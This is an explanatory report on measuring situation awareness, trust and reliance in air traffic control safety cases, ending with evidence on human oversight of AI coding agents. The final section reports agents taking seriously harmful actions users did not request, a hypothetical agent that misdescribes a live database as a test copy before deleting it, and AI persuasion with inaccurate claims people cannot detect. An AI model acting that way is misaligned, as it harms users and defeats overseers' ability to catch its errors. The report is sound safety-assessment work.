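In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the screens stay on and the traffic keeps moving. The researcher first asks whether the controller is ready for a question. The time the controller takes to accept indicates her workload, and the time she then takes to answer correctly indicates her situation awareness. A controller who knows where to look will answer quickly even if she hasn't memorised the details. But a busy controller can put off the question until things are quieter, and the busy moments may be the ones researchers most want to study.

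The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves. In its short form, they rate their understanding of the situation, the demand on their attention and the supply of attention they have available, each from 1 to 7. The score is:

Situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose a controller rates her understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4. Her score is 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. If the traffic thins out and she lowers her demand rating to 2, her score rises to 8, even though she understands the situation no better. The score therefore mixes awareness with workload. It also depends on people knowing what they have missed, and a controller who has not noticed an aircraft has no reason to give her understanding a low rating.

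Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, has published two reviews comparing these methods, and her company, SA Technologies, lists both among its publications. Her 2021 review of SAGAT and SPAM found that SAGAT detected differences between designs or conditions more consistently, and that freezing the simulation did not generally harm performance, while SPAM's questions sometimes interfered with the task. Her 2020 review found that people's ratings of their own awareness often diverged from objective measures of it. Her conclusions favour her own method, so a similar review by someone with no stake in the result would be useful. The finding about self-ratings seems safer than the comparison of SAGAT and SPAM, because there is a clear reason to expect it.

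In a safety argument, SAGAT or SPAM results can support a claim that a display gives people the information they need, but they cannot show that people will act on it in time. A SART score mainly shows how confident people feel, which is still useful to know if they are wrong about the situation.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do. A controller may say she distrusts a tool but follow its suggestions because she has no time to check them. Another may say she trusts it and still work everything out for herself.

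Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 7, for example that the system is reliable or that it is deceptive. EUROCONTROL's version for controllers is the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). Controllers rate how often the system was useful, reliable, accurate, understandable and robust, and how often they felt confident working with it.

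Neither questionnaire can show whether trust is calibrated, because a high score is appropriate only if the tool is reliable. To measure calibration, researchers have to give people both correct and incorrect advice and record which advice they accept.

Suppose a new tool suggests how to resolve each conflict. In a simulation, controllers receive 200 suggestions, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. They try version A, which shows only the suggestion, and version B, which adds a fluent explanation:

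| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 153 of 180 (85%) | 171 of 180 (95%) |
| Right suggestions rejected (under-reliance) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (over-reliance) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 161 of 200 (80.5%) | 174 of 200 (87%) |

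Controllers are worse at telling good advice from bad with version B than with version A. With version A, they accept right suggestions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with version B the gap is only 10 points. Version B still has the better overall figure because 90% of the suggestions were right, so accepting almost everything produces a good score. Controllers would probably also give version B a higher trust score.

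Which version is safer depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A controller who rejects a correct suggestion may find another good solution and lose only a few seconds, but if she accepts a wrong one, she may turn two aircraft towards each other.

If the safety case credits the controller with catching wrong suggestions, the over-reliance rate is an estimate of the human error probability for that action. Suppose the tool makes 50,000 suggestions a year and one in 1,000 is wrong. Controllers would accept about 30 of the 50 wrong suggestions with version A, and more than 40 with version B. Neither result would justify giving the controller much credit in the safety case.

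The estimate is also rough, because 12 acceptances in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, even if every trial were independent. A test in which one suggestion in ten is wrong may also make people more suspicious than they would be in service, where they might go weeks without seeing an error. The real over-reliance rate could therefore be higher than the measured one.

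It also helps to have people write down their own answer before they see the tool's. Otherwise, researchers can't tell a controller who already had the right solution from one who followed the advice. They can run the same kind of test on chatbots and AI agents, although it is harder to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

### Are these just labels?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to how the field uses concepts such as situation awareness. They call these concepts folk models, meaning everyday ideas that sound scientific but explain very little. They argue that such concepts replace one label with another, are hard to prove wrong, and are applied to too many situations.

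The amber alert shows how this can happen. If we say the controller missed the alert because she lost situation awareness, but our only evidence that she lost it is that she missed the alert, the explanation is circular and doesn't identify anything the designer could change. It can also do harm, because an investigator or a court can treat "losing situation awareness" as something the controller did wrong.

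Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support each of the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from performance, using behaviour and physiology as well as ratings, and that the concepts help distinguish problems. For example, an overloaded controller may need fewer tasks, while one who trusts an alert too much may need to see more evidence of its mistakes.

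The reply is convincing when the measurement is independent of the failure. If researchers freeze the simulation before the conflict and find that most controllers do not know about one of the aircraft, they have learned something they could not have learned from the later misses alone. They can also predict that those controllers will miss the conflict, and the prediction could be wrong because the controllers might resolve it anyway. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still holds when somebody applies a label such as "loss of situation awareness" only after an accident. An assessor can therefore ask what measurement supports the label, and whether anyone made it before they knew the outcome.

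### The CODA trials

CODA, a SESAR research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, tried to use such measurements while controllers were working. Its assistant predicts traffic, upcoming tasks and the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. When it predicts a problem, it proposes handing some flights to an AI tool.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated assistant with three modes. In the first, the assistant only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends a change and waits for approval. In the third, it makes the change and the controller can veto it. The assistant handles only non-critical support tasks, and the controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

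An assistant like this needs an accurate model of the controller. Cañas and colleagues tested their model with three controllers and two traffic scenarios. In the first scenario, traffic rose from low to medium and ISA ratings rose with it, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. In the second, traffic stayed high and then fell slightly, but the ratings kept rising slowly, and the correlation was −0.21. They suggest that the controllers were running out of mental resources after a long period of high demand. This is plausible, and it would make aircraft counts a poor estimate of workload late in a busy session.

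The other measures agreed less well. In the first scenario, two of the three controllers blinked less as traffic rose, as expected, and part of the third controller's recording was missing. The EEG workload index rose slightly and steadily, but its trend didn't change with the traffic. In the second scenario, nobody's blink rate changed. The researchers had expected this because they thought the effects of workload and fatigue would cancel out. But the same result would have appeared if neither workload nor fatigue had changed, so it is very weak support for the model and a good example of what worried Dekker and Hollnagel.

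The predictions are not entirely consistent. Early in the paper, Cañas and colleagues predict that stress will rise in both scenarios, but their results table gives the prediction for the first scenario as no change, which matches what they found. CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024) set out the project's validation objectives and methods before the trials. This is good practice, and an assessor should compare such a plan with the final results.

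The complete assistant had its final trial in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. Four controllers worked with it in a realistic simulator while people playing pilots talked to them by radio. Traffic built up gradually in one scenario, fell in another and came in two sudden peaks in a third. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
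| Situation awareness and vigilance | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts at peak traffic | Measurably fewer |
| Number of flights handled, and cost | No measurable improvement |

The workload result is the most interesting because the assistant was supposed to relieve controllers at busy times. Bonelli attributes it partly to the controllers still learning the system and partly to their having to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. If the second explanation is right, practice won't remove all of the extra work. With only four controllers, the result could also be "no significant change" even if workload really rose or fell.

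The project's accounts of the trials do not fully agree. CODA's news item about its final validation report lists workload among the improvements. Bonelli also states that EEG reliably assessed all four mental states in real time, while Cañas and colleagues found that EEG alone varied too much between individuals to calibrate a general model. Cañas is a co-author of both. Both statements could be true if the EEG worked well once the team had adjusted it to each controller, but Bonelli does not give the figures needed to check this.

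The fall in conflicts is the result that matters most for safety, but Bonelli does not say how many conflicts there were, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is. Veyrié and colleagues call the trial results preliminary and do not claim that CODA has shown a gain in capacity. They recommend that future validation combine task results, measures such as workload, and measures of how well the person and the AI work together.

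CODA also combined physiological signals, questionnaires and system logs into a single index of human–AI teaming. Bonelli considers it a strong indicator of how well controllers and AI collaborate. An index like this could help designers compare prototypes, but a safety assessor needs the separate results because a high trust rating could offset a missed conflict in the combined score.

### When the measures disagree

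Disagreement between measures is normal. Hart found that workload ratings sometimes follow performance and sometimes don't, and that studies of workload and situation awareness have reported positive correlations, negative correlations and none at all. Averaging the results, or picking the most encouraging one, would throw away useful information. For the amber alert, an assessor might reason like this:

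| What the simulation found | What might explain it | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Low reported workload, but missed conflicts | Controllers were bored, relied on the alert too much, or never knew they had missed anything | The system has not met its requirement. Find the cause before changing it |
| High reported workload, but no missed conflicts | Controllers made up for a poor design by working harder | The claim holds for the traffic tested, but the margin may be small. Test longer sessions and busier traffic |
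| Good answers to SAGAT questions, but late action | Controllers understood the problem but had awkward controls or unclear authority | The system has not met its requirement, and a clearer display probably won't fix it |
| High trust, and wrong suggestions accepted | The tool looked more reliable than it was | Do not credit controllers with catching its errors |

Suppose 12 controllers each face five genuine conflicts and together miss 6 of the 60, while giving an average ISA rating of 2. The misses matter just as much even though the controllers were comfortable. The low ratings make overload a less likely cause, so the assessor should look at the display, the false alarms and how long the controllers had gone without an alert.

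A safety case should put task performance first and use measures of workload, situation awareness and trust to explain it, much as nuclear validations separate pass/fail measures from diagnostic ones. If the case claims that controllers will respond to genuine conflicts in time, the main evidence should be how often they did so in realistic conditions, including when the automation was wrong.

A bad score can count against a claim even when performance looks good. If every controller responds in time but most rate their workload at 5, the assessor has a reason to ask for a harder test. A good score should not count equally in favour of an untested claim, because people can feel calm, well informed and confident while an aircraft they have not noticed is turning towards another.

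## Separate or combined human factors and safety cases

A team that has measured how often controllers catch a mistake can record the result in a separate human factors document, in a chapter of a single safety case, or in a module. A module is a self-contained part of a safety case with a written statement of what it supplies to the other parts and what it needs from them. Where the team records the result affects whether the people arguing that the system is safe find it and use it correctly.

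| Arrangement | Where people use it | How evidence about people reaches the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Separate document | EUROCONTROL's Human Factors Case, SESAR's assessment reports, usability engineering files for medical devices | Somebody has to carry the findings across |
| Part of one safety case | UK hazardous sites, UK nuclear plants, British military aircraft | The authors support their claims about people in the same case |
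| Module with a formal interface | A trial on military aircraft systems, and a proposal for civil aviation | A written contract links a claim in one module to a need in another |

Some regimes mix separate and combined approaches. British defence projects, for example, keep a separate human factors register, although the safety case for a military aircraft also covers its crew. In American nuclear licensing, human factors has its own review criteria within a single application.

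### Reasons to keep them apart

Human factors work competes with the rest of a project for money, and Mellett and Nendick note that project managers often find it hard to justify a budget for it. A separate human factors case has its own coordinator, specialists and timetable, so a manager who wants to cut the work has to do so openly. When human factors is a chapter of a larger safety case, the manager can replace two weeks of simulator trials with a paragraph of expert opinion, and the cut is harder to notice because the chapter is still there.

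A separate human factors case can also cover benefits and job satisfaction. There is little reason for a safety case for the amber conflict alert to mention that controllers could handle more aircraft with it, or that some of them find the job duller. The control centre needs to know both before it pays for the system.

Herman Baret of Maastricht gave another reason for keeping the two cases apart. According to Mellett and Nendick's record of his 2007 talk, the Human Factors Case needs creativity, while the safety case has a mandatory regulatory baseline. In a workshop, a controller can say that she might start dismissing alerts unread, and nobody has to prove anything yet. If her remark goes straight into a document for the regulator, somebody has to resolve it before the system can open, and her colleagues may stop raising such concerns. Participants at the same event said that some managers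 already avoided human factors work because they feared it would find problems.

Baret's argument is strongest early in a project. Once a simulation has shown that controllers dismiss real alerts, the people writing the safety case need that result, even if it is unwelcome.

EUROCONTROL did not intend its Human Factors Case process to be part of a safety case, but it did plan a way to link the two. In *Safety Assurance in the Safety Lifecycle*, a set of training slides, Fowler (2008) tells safety assessors to add safety-related issues from the Human Factors Case to the project's safety plan, as objectives or activities. For example, the issue "controllers may dismiss real alerts" could become a task to measure how often they do. But Fowler lets the project decide whether to analyse human factors issues at all, so there may be none to add.

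### Reasons to combine them

Human and technical failures affect each other. Suppose engineers make the conflict alert more sensitive, so it detects more conflicts in their tests but produces twice as many false alarms. An engineer who sees only the software results would call this an improvement, even if controllers then start to ignore the alert. A human factors specialist who tested the old version might never hear about the change. Inge, Potiron and colleagues (2025) argue in *Integration of Human Factors into Complex System Safety* that designers should consider people as part of the system's architecture, not just as potential causes of failure.

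A separate file can also go unread. One group at the 2007 workshop advised specialists against delivering their work as reports, because people do not always read or understand them.

Regulators of hazardous sites in Britain expect the main safety report to include the human factors argument. Lloyd's Register quotes an official assessment criterion under which the report should show that systems people interact with are reliable and take account of users' needs. The criterion covers control rooms, permits to work, training and warning signs, among other things.

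Even in a combined regime, a safety case can lack the human factors evidence it needs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed how Hitachi-GE had brought together its human factors analysis to support the wider safety case for the UK ABWR reactor, and made no formal findings. Another reactor, the BWRX-300, did less well at an earlier stage of review. ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Human Factors* found that the human error probabilities in its risk model had no formal support. The company had analysed the tasks but had not submitted the analysis. ONR expects a future safety case to justify the figures through task analysis or simulation.

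NATS, Britain's main air traffic provider, used an arrangement with some of the advantages of both separate and combined cases. According to Mellett and Nendick's summary of a talk by Nic Turley, the human factors group was part of the Division of Safety but had its own assurance framework. The group looked for benefits as well as risks. Its specialists managed work packages within projects and entered their requirements and risks in the project databases, where engineers could see them. The group also supplied evidence for the safety case for iFACTS, a set of tools for predicting conflicts in London's airspace.

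Turley thought the group's position in the organisation was critical. This seems plausible, because a specialist who works alongside the people writing the safety case can tell them directly that an assumption is wrong. But the system was not due to enter service until 2009, so at the time of the talk it was too early to know whether the arrangement had made iFACTS safer.

### Nimrod and paper safety

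On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the aircraft's safety case had failed to prevent the accident.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, said that the Nimrod's manufacturers took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. They left 40% of the risks open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave called this kind of work "paper safety".

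The crew had no chance of controlling the fire, so a better account of how they would respond to an emergency would not have saved them. The base's engineers might have helped much earlier, since they would have known more than the authors about the condition of the ageing fleet.

Haddon-Cave recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, backed by one risk register, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, senior executives had similarly told Lord Cullen that they were surprised by how valuable their employees' input was. The Military Aviation Authority's manual and ONR's inspection guide on safety cases now draw on the Nimrod findings.

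This is a good argument for keeping one shared list of risks and asking operators about it, but a weaker one for putting everything in one document. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases for being too long and for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Copying in a whole Human Factors Case, including its entries on job satisfaction and awkward menus, would make both problems worse. The safety case needs to include the findings that affect its credited human actions, and can refer readers elsewhere for the rest.

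### Modules and assurance contracts

Modular safety cases are meant to let different teams write separate parts without losing the connections between them. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) developed the idea for aircraft computers that engineers can reconfigure. If every new configuration needed a completely new safety case, the airline or air force would lose much of the benefit of flexible equipment.

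The author of each module states what other authors need to know about it. For a module on controllers and the amber alert, this might include:

- **Claims it supports:** controllers respond to at least 95% of genuine alerts within 30 seconds.
- **Evidence:** a simulator trial with 12 controllers.
- **Context:** busy daytime traffic, with two controllers at each screen.
- **Claims it needs from other modules:** no more than one alert in five is false.

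An assurance contract is a technical record of why a claim in one module meets a need in another. *Consolidated New Approval Method* (Bull, Latham and colleagues, 2015) proposes such contracts for changes that affect several parts of aviation at once. In its example, the aircraft's module needs two software functions to reach assurance level B on a particular processor. The software's module supports level A for one function and level B for the other, on three processors including the required one. The contract records that this meets the aircraft module's need.

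The contexts have to be compatible too. If the safety case assumes one controller at each screen and the trial used two, the 95% result may not apply. Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the severe effects hidden assumptions can have when engineers reuse a component in a new setting.

If both sides keep to the contract, a change in one module need not affect the other. For example, the centre could redesign its training course, confirm that controllers still meet the 95% claim, and leave the technical argument unchanged. Without a contract, somebody might have to review the whole case after such a change.

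The method has proved difficult to use. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, tried it on an aircraft system in a project that the UK Ministry of Defence funded in 2006. They first recorded the contracts in tables, as Kelly had suggested, but the tables had no place to explain why one claim supported another, so they replaced each table with a short argument.

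Checking that contexts matched was "extremely problematic", because teams in different fields rarely describe the same conditions in the same terms. Human factors is likely to have the same problem. An engineer might define busy traffic as 40 aircraft an hour, while a human factors specialist defines it as a workload rating of 4 out of 5. Fenn and colleagues settled for the more practical test of whether both contexts can be true at once and whether the supporting claim holds wherever the other module relies on it.

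Someone also has to be responsible for the safety case as a whole. Bull and colleagues make each module's owner responsible for its contents and an "argument architect" responsible for the contracts between modules. They report that managing the boundaries between organisations is a known weakness in aviation, and that the job sometimes falls to nobody or to the regulator, who they think should not do it. Kelly adds that risks arising only from interactions between parts need their own module. The effect of false alarms on controllers' trust is probably one such risk, because neither the software team nor the human factors team can assess it alone.

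All this can produce a lot of documentation. Bull and colleagues illustrate the approach with a ground vehicle whose safety argument has about 100 modules. They reasonably attribute the complexity to the vehicle itself, but Haddon-Cave had seen argument diagrams several yards long and warned that people find false comfort in complexity. For a single alert, one human factors module and a one-page contract should be enough.

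### When the two cases disagree

Suppose the conflict alert now also suggests which way to turn an aircraft, and the suggestion is occasionally wrong. The controller is supposed to notice the wrong suggestions and ignore them. The technical safety case assumes that she catches 9 in 10. Later, the human factors team runs a simulation and finds that under high workload she catches only 7 in 10.

The centre expects 100 bad alerts a year. For simplicity, this example assumes that every one she misses creates a conflict, and that a separate last-minute alarm prevents 19 in 20 of these conflicts from becoming a loss of separation, in which two aircraft pass closer than the rules allow. The safety case permits one loss of separation a year from this cause.

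| | Technical case's assumption | All bad alerts occur under high workload | 40 of the 100 occur under high workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad alerts missed each year | 10 | 30 | 18 |
| Losses of separation each year | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Within the limit? | Yes | No | Barely |

If the controller catches 70% of bad alerts instead of 90%, the share missed rises from 10% to 30%, so the residual risk triples.

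The last column is less alarming because it uses the lower catch rate only for busy periods. It also depends on her catching 9 in 10 at quieter times, which the team would have to test. The 7 in 10 is uncertain too. If it came from 28 catches in 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 83%, and at 53% she would miss 47 of the 100.

The technical safety case has to change because it assumes something the simulation contradicted. Its writers should recalculate the risk with the measured rates and decide what to do if it is over the limit. They could switch off the suggestions in heavy traffic, or improve the software until it produces no more than 33 bad alerts a year, which would bring the number missed back to about 10 even at the lower catch rate. The human factors case should keep its catch rate of 7 in 10 until somebody tests a new design, because changing it to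 9 would make the two documents agree without making anyone safer.

This mismatch could go unnoticed in two separate documents until somebody read both. A contract should reveal it as soon as the architect compares the claim one module needs with the claim the other supports. Bull and colleagues advise authors to ask for the minimum they need. Here, 20 misses a year would still meet the limit, so the contract should require 8 in 10, not 9. The teams would then not have to argue over a result of 85%, though 7 in 10 would still be too low if every bad alert came at a busy time.

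### Signs that the interface has failed

Reviewers can often spot a poor connection between the two cases without repeating any of the tests. One sign is an assumption that nobody is responsible for checking. If the controllers' results depend on no more than one alert in five being false, somebody has to monitor the false alert rate once the system is in use and tell both teams if it rises. A reviewer can ask who that person is. If the software team and the control centre each think it is the other's job, the rate is not being monitored.

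Another is crediting the same person twice. Suppose the last-minute alarm sounds at the same controller's desk. The technical case now relies on her both to catch the bad alert and to respond to the alarm, but it counts her response only as part of the figure for how well the alarm works. If she is overloaded and responds to only 3 in 4 alarms, the 30 bad alerts she misses each year lead to 7.5 losses of separation instead of 1.5. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) covers this kind of dependency between actions, which is easy to overlook when each document mentions only one of them.

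Reviewers should also look for issues that someone has closed by writing "training". The human factors log might read "Controllers may miss bad alerts. Closed: training", and the safety case might then cite that entry as proof that the risk is controlled. But the 7 in 10 result may have come from controllers who had already taken the training. The entry should stay open until trained controllers reach the required rate in a test. Haddon-Cave repeats a related warning from Kelly about safety cases that claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a hazard log, where the real position is less settled.

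### Which arrangement produces safer systems?

Nobody appears to have compared similar projects with separate and combined cases to see which had fewer accidents or errors, and researchers are still some way from being able to. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli et al., 2020) treats it as an open question which research methods could show whether safety cases work at all.

The available examples do not settle whether human factors and safety cases should be separate or combined. Maastricht was happy with its separate cases but reported no figures on controllers' performance. The Nimrod disaster shows that a safety case can fail badly when its authors leave out the people who use the equipment. But the Nimrod authors also left known risks open, so a different document structure might not have helped.

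In a smaller, feasible study, researchers could take the credited human actions from a sample of safety cases and try to trace each one to a test under the right conditions. If they could trace 80% of the actions in combined cases and 40% in separate ones, that would be useful evidence about the interface, though not about accidents.

Until somebody does this, it makes sense to choose according to who holds the evidence. If one company designs the system, trains the operators and runs the site, a human factors chapter in its safety case is simplest, provided that specialists write it and have their own budget. Formal contracts are more worthwhile when several organisations each hold part of the evidence, as in air traffic control and frontier AI, because no single author can check all the assumptions.

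## Evidence on how people use and supervise frontier AI

A safety case for a frontier AI model might rely on users to notice wrong answers, or on people supervising an AI agent (a model that can run commands and change files by itself) to stop it before it does damage. Researchers have only recently started to measure how often people succeed at either. Many of the studies are about programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale, and some of the best data come from a company that sells an agent.

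### Five conditions for effective oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so putting somebody in the role is not enough. They list three conditions for noticing a problem and two for doing something about it. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a company's live customer database and a programmer is supposed to stop it:

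| Condition | Question | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Does the programmer have the right information? | The screen shows the command but not which database it will delete |
| Information detection | Can she notice the part that matters? | It is the sixtieth request of the day and looks like the others |
| Information interpretation | Does she understand what it means? | The agent describes the database as a test copy, and she believes it |
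| Oversight capability | Does she have the authority, skill and willingness to act? | She thinks only her manager may stop the job |
| Intervention feasibility | Is there something she can do that would work? | The agent has already deleted the database |

The programmer saves the database only if all five conditions hold. If each held 90% of the time when the ones before it did, the programmer would save the database only 59% of the time. A developer's claim that "the user can stop the agent at any time" concerns only the last two conditions.

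Gaube and colleagues tried a template based on the framework in four areas, including air traffic control and hiring. In the hiring example, writing down everyone's role showed that two official overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. The framework is a good checklist, but it doesn't provide failure rates, which have to come from experiments and usage data.

### Noticing a dangerous action

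Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because if 99 requests in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, which is more informative about whether they pay attention. They do push back when they have an opinion about a plan, though they probably reject many plans because they want something else, not because they see a danger.

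To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. If a safety case relied on these testers to stop dangerous commands, their human error probability would be about 86%.

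Testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared for each tester. If it did not, some of the drop could be because careless testers clicked through more requests and so made up more of the later results.

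Anthropic ran the same commands past an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. It gives enough figures to work out how the two overlap:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A safety case could use both, with the person as a backup for the check, but adding the testers would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through (5%), when they would have caught about 16 if the two kinds of failure were independent. This is probably because a command subtle enough to get past the check is also hard for a person to spot. People who saw only a handful of requests a day might look at each one harder, but that would need testing.

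The testers in this study worked in a made-up environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer guarding her own company's database might do better. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the requests with its automated check, so an independent team should repeat the study. Still, even if real programmers caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would miss nearly 60% of them.

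Anthropic's data from actual use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The finding undermines any safety argument that relies on a person approving an agent's actions one by one. It will probably hold for the next model, because it depends mainly on how people respond to a long run of harmless requests. A better model would make dangerous requests less often, which is unlikely to make people more alert to them.

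How often the question comes up may change, because in August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for most subscribers. Claude Code now hands decisions back to the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Crediting the user would help a safety case most in these situations, but the experiment did not cover them.

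### Judging what a model says

A person who reads a request carefully may still believe a false explanation of it. The best recent evidence on how people respond to what models tell them comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The shifts in agreement below are relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

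| Who did the persuading | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

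The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which is the most worrying result for a safety argument. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. This undermines the argument that some model mistakes are acceptable because users will notice them.

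It is less clear how far the result applies to someone supervising an agent. A participant discussing immigration policy had little chance to look anything up, whereas a programmer can check which database a command refers to. But she has to decide to check, and a long, confident explanation gives her less reason to. Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment on personnel selection in which explanations did not reduce the damage from wrong AI advice, as would be expected if people treat an explanation as a sign of quality.

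The effects on opinion mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the shift caused by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the shift caused by human persuaders was no longer detectable. This makes lasting changes in public opinion somewhat less of a worry, but it doesn't help when a persuaded person has to approve something in the next ten seconds.

The AI's advantage will probably carry over to the next model, since it appeared with six models from four companies and any new model can write just as much. Accuracy varied widely between the models, so a developer would have to measure it again for each new model. The experiment with the slowed-down AI also suggests that a deployer could test a limit on how much the model writes when it asks a person for a decision.

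### How supervision changes with experience

New users of Claude Code behave differently from experienced ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares them using data from late 2025 and early 2026:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions where the agent runs without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

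In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This is plausible, and would be a sensible way to supervise a capable assistant. But most interruptions have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some interrupted because they already had what they needed. An interruption rate of 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from start to stop) therefore doesn't show that anybody catches harmful actions.

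The comparison also does not separate the effects of practice from those of personality. The experienced group had completed around 750 sessions within five months of signing up, and people who use a tool that much may have trusted it more from the beginning.

Agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models were supervised less on harder tasks. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not check most of them by hand for privacy reasons.

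These findings undermine a safety case that assumes people will keep their initial settings. According to the later Anthropic study, by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off approvals or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. If the developer tests supervision with new users on default settings, the results may not apply to the people who use the agent most. The percentages will probably change with the next model, but the trend will probably continue in the same direction, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives people fewer reasons to watch it.

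Experience with AI can also reduce a person's ability to intervene. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who hand a task to AI get less practice at it and may lose the expertise they need to supervise it. They cite a study of this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. Evidence about skilled supervisors in a safety case can therefore go out of date. A test on programmers who learned to code without AI may not predict how well those who join the company in five years will supervise it.

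### Why surveys of users are weak evidence

Two studies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show why a deployer might be misled if it skipped these measurements and just asked its staff whether they supervise the AI well.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

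The slowdown finding is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and newer tools. The ten returning programmers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and the newcomers 4% faster, though both results were compatible with no change. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and that it needed a different experimental design.

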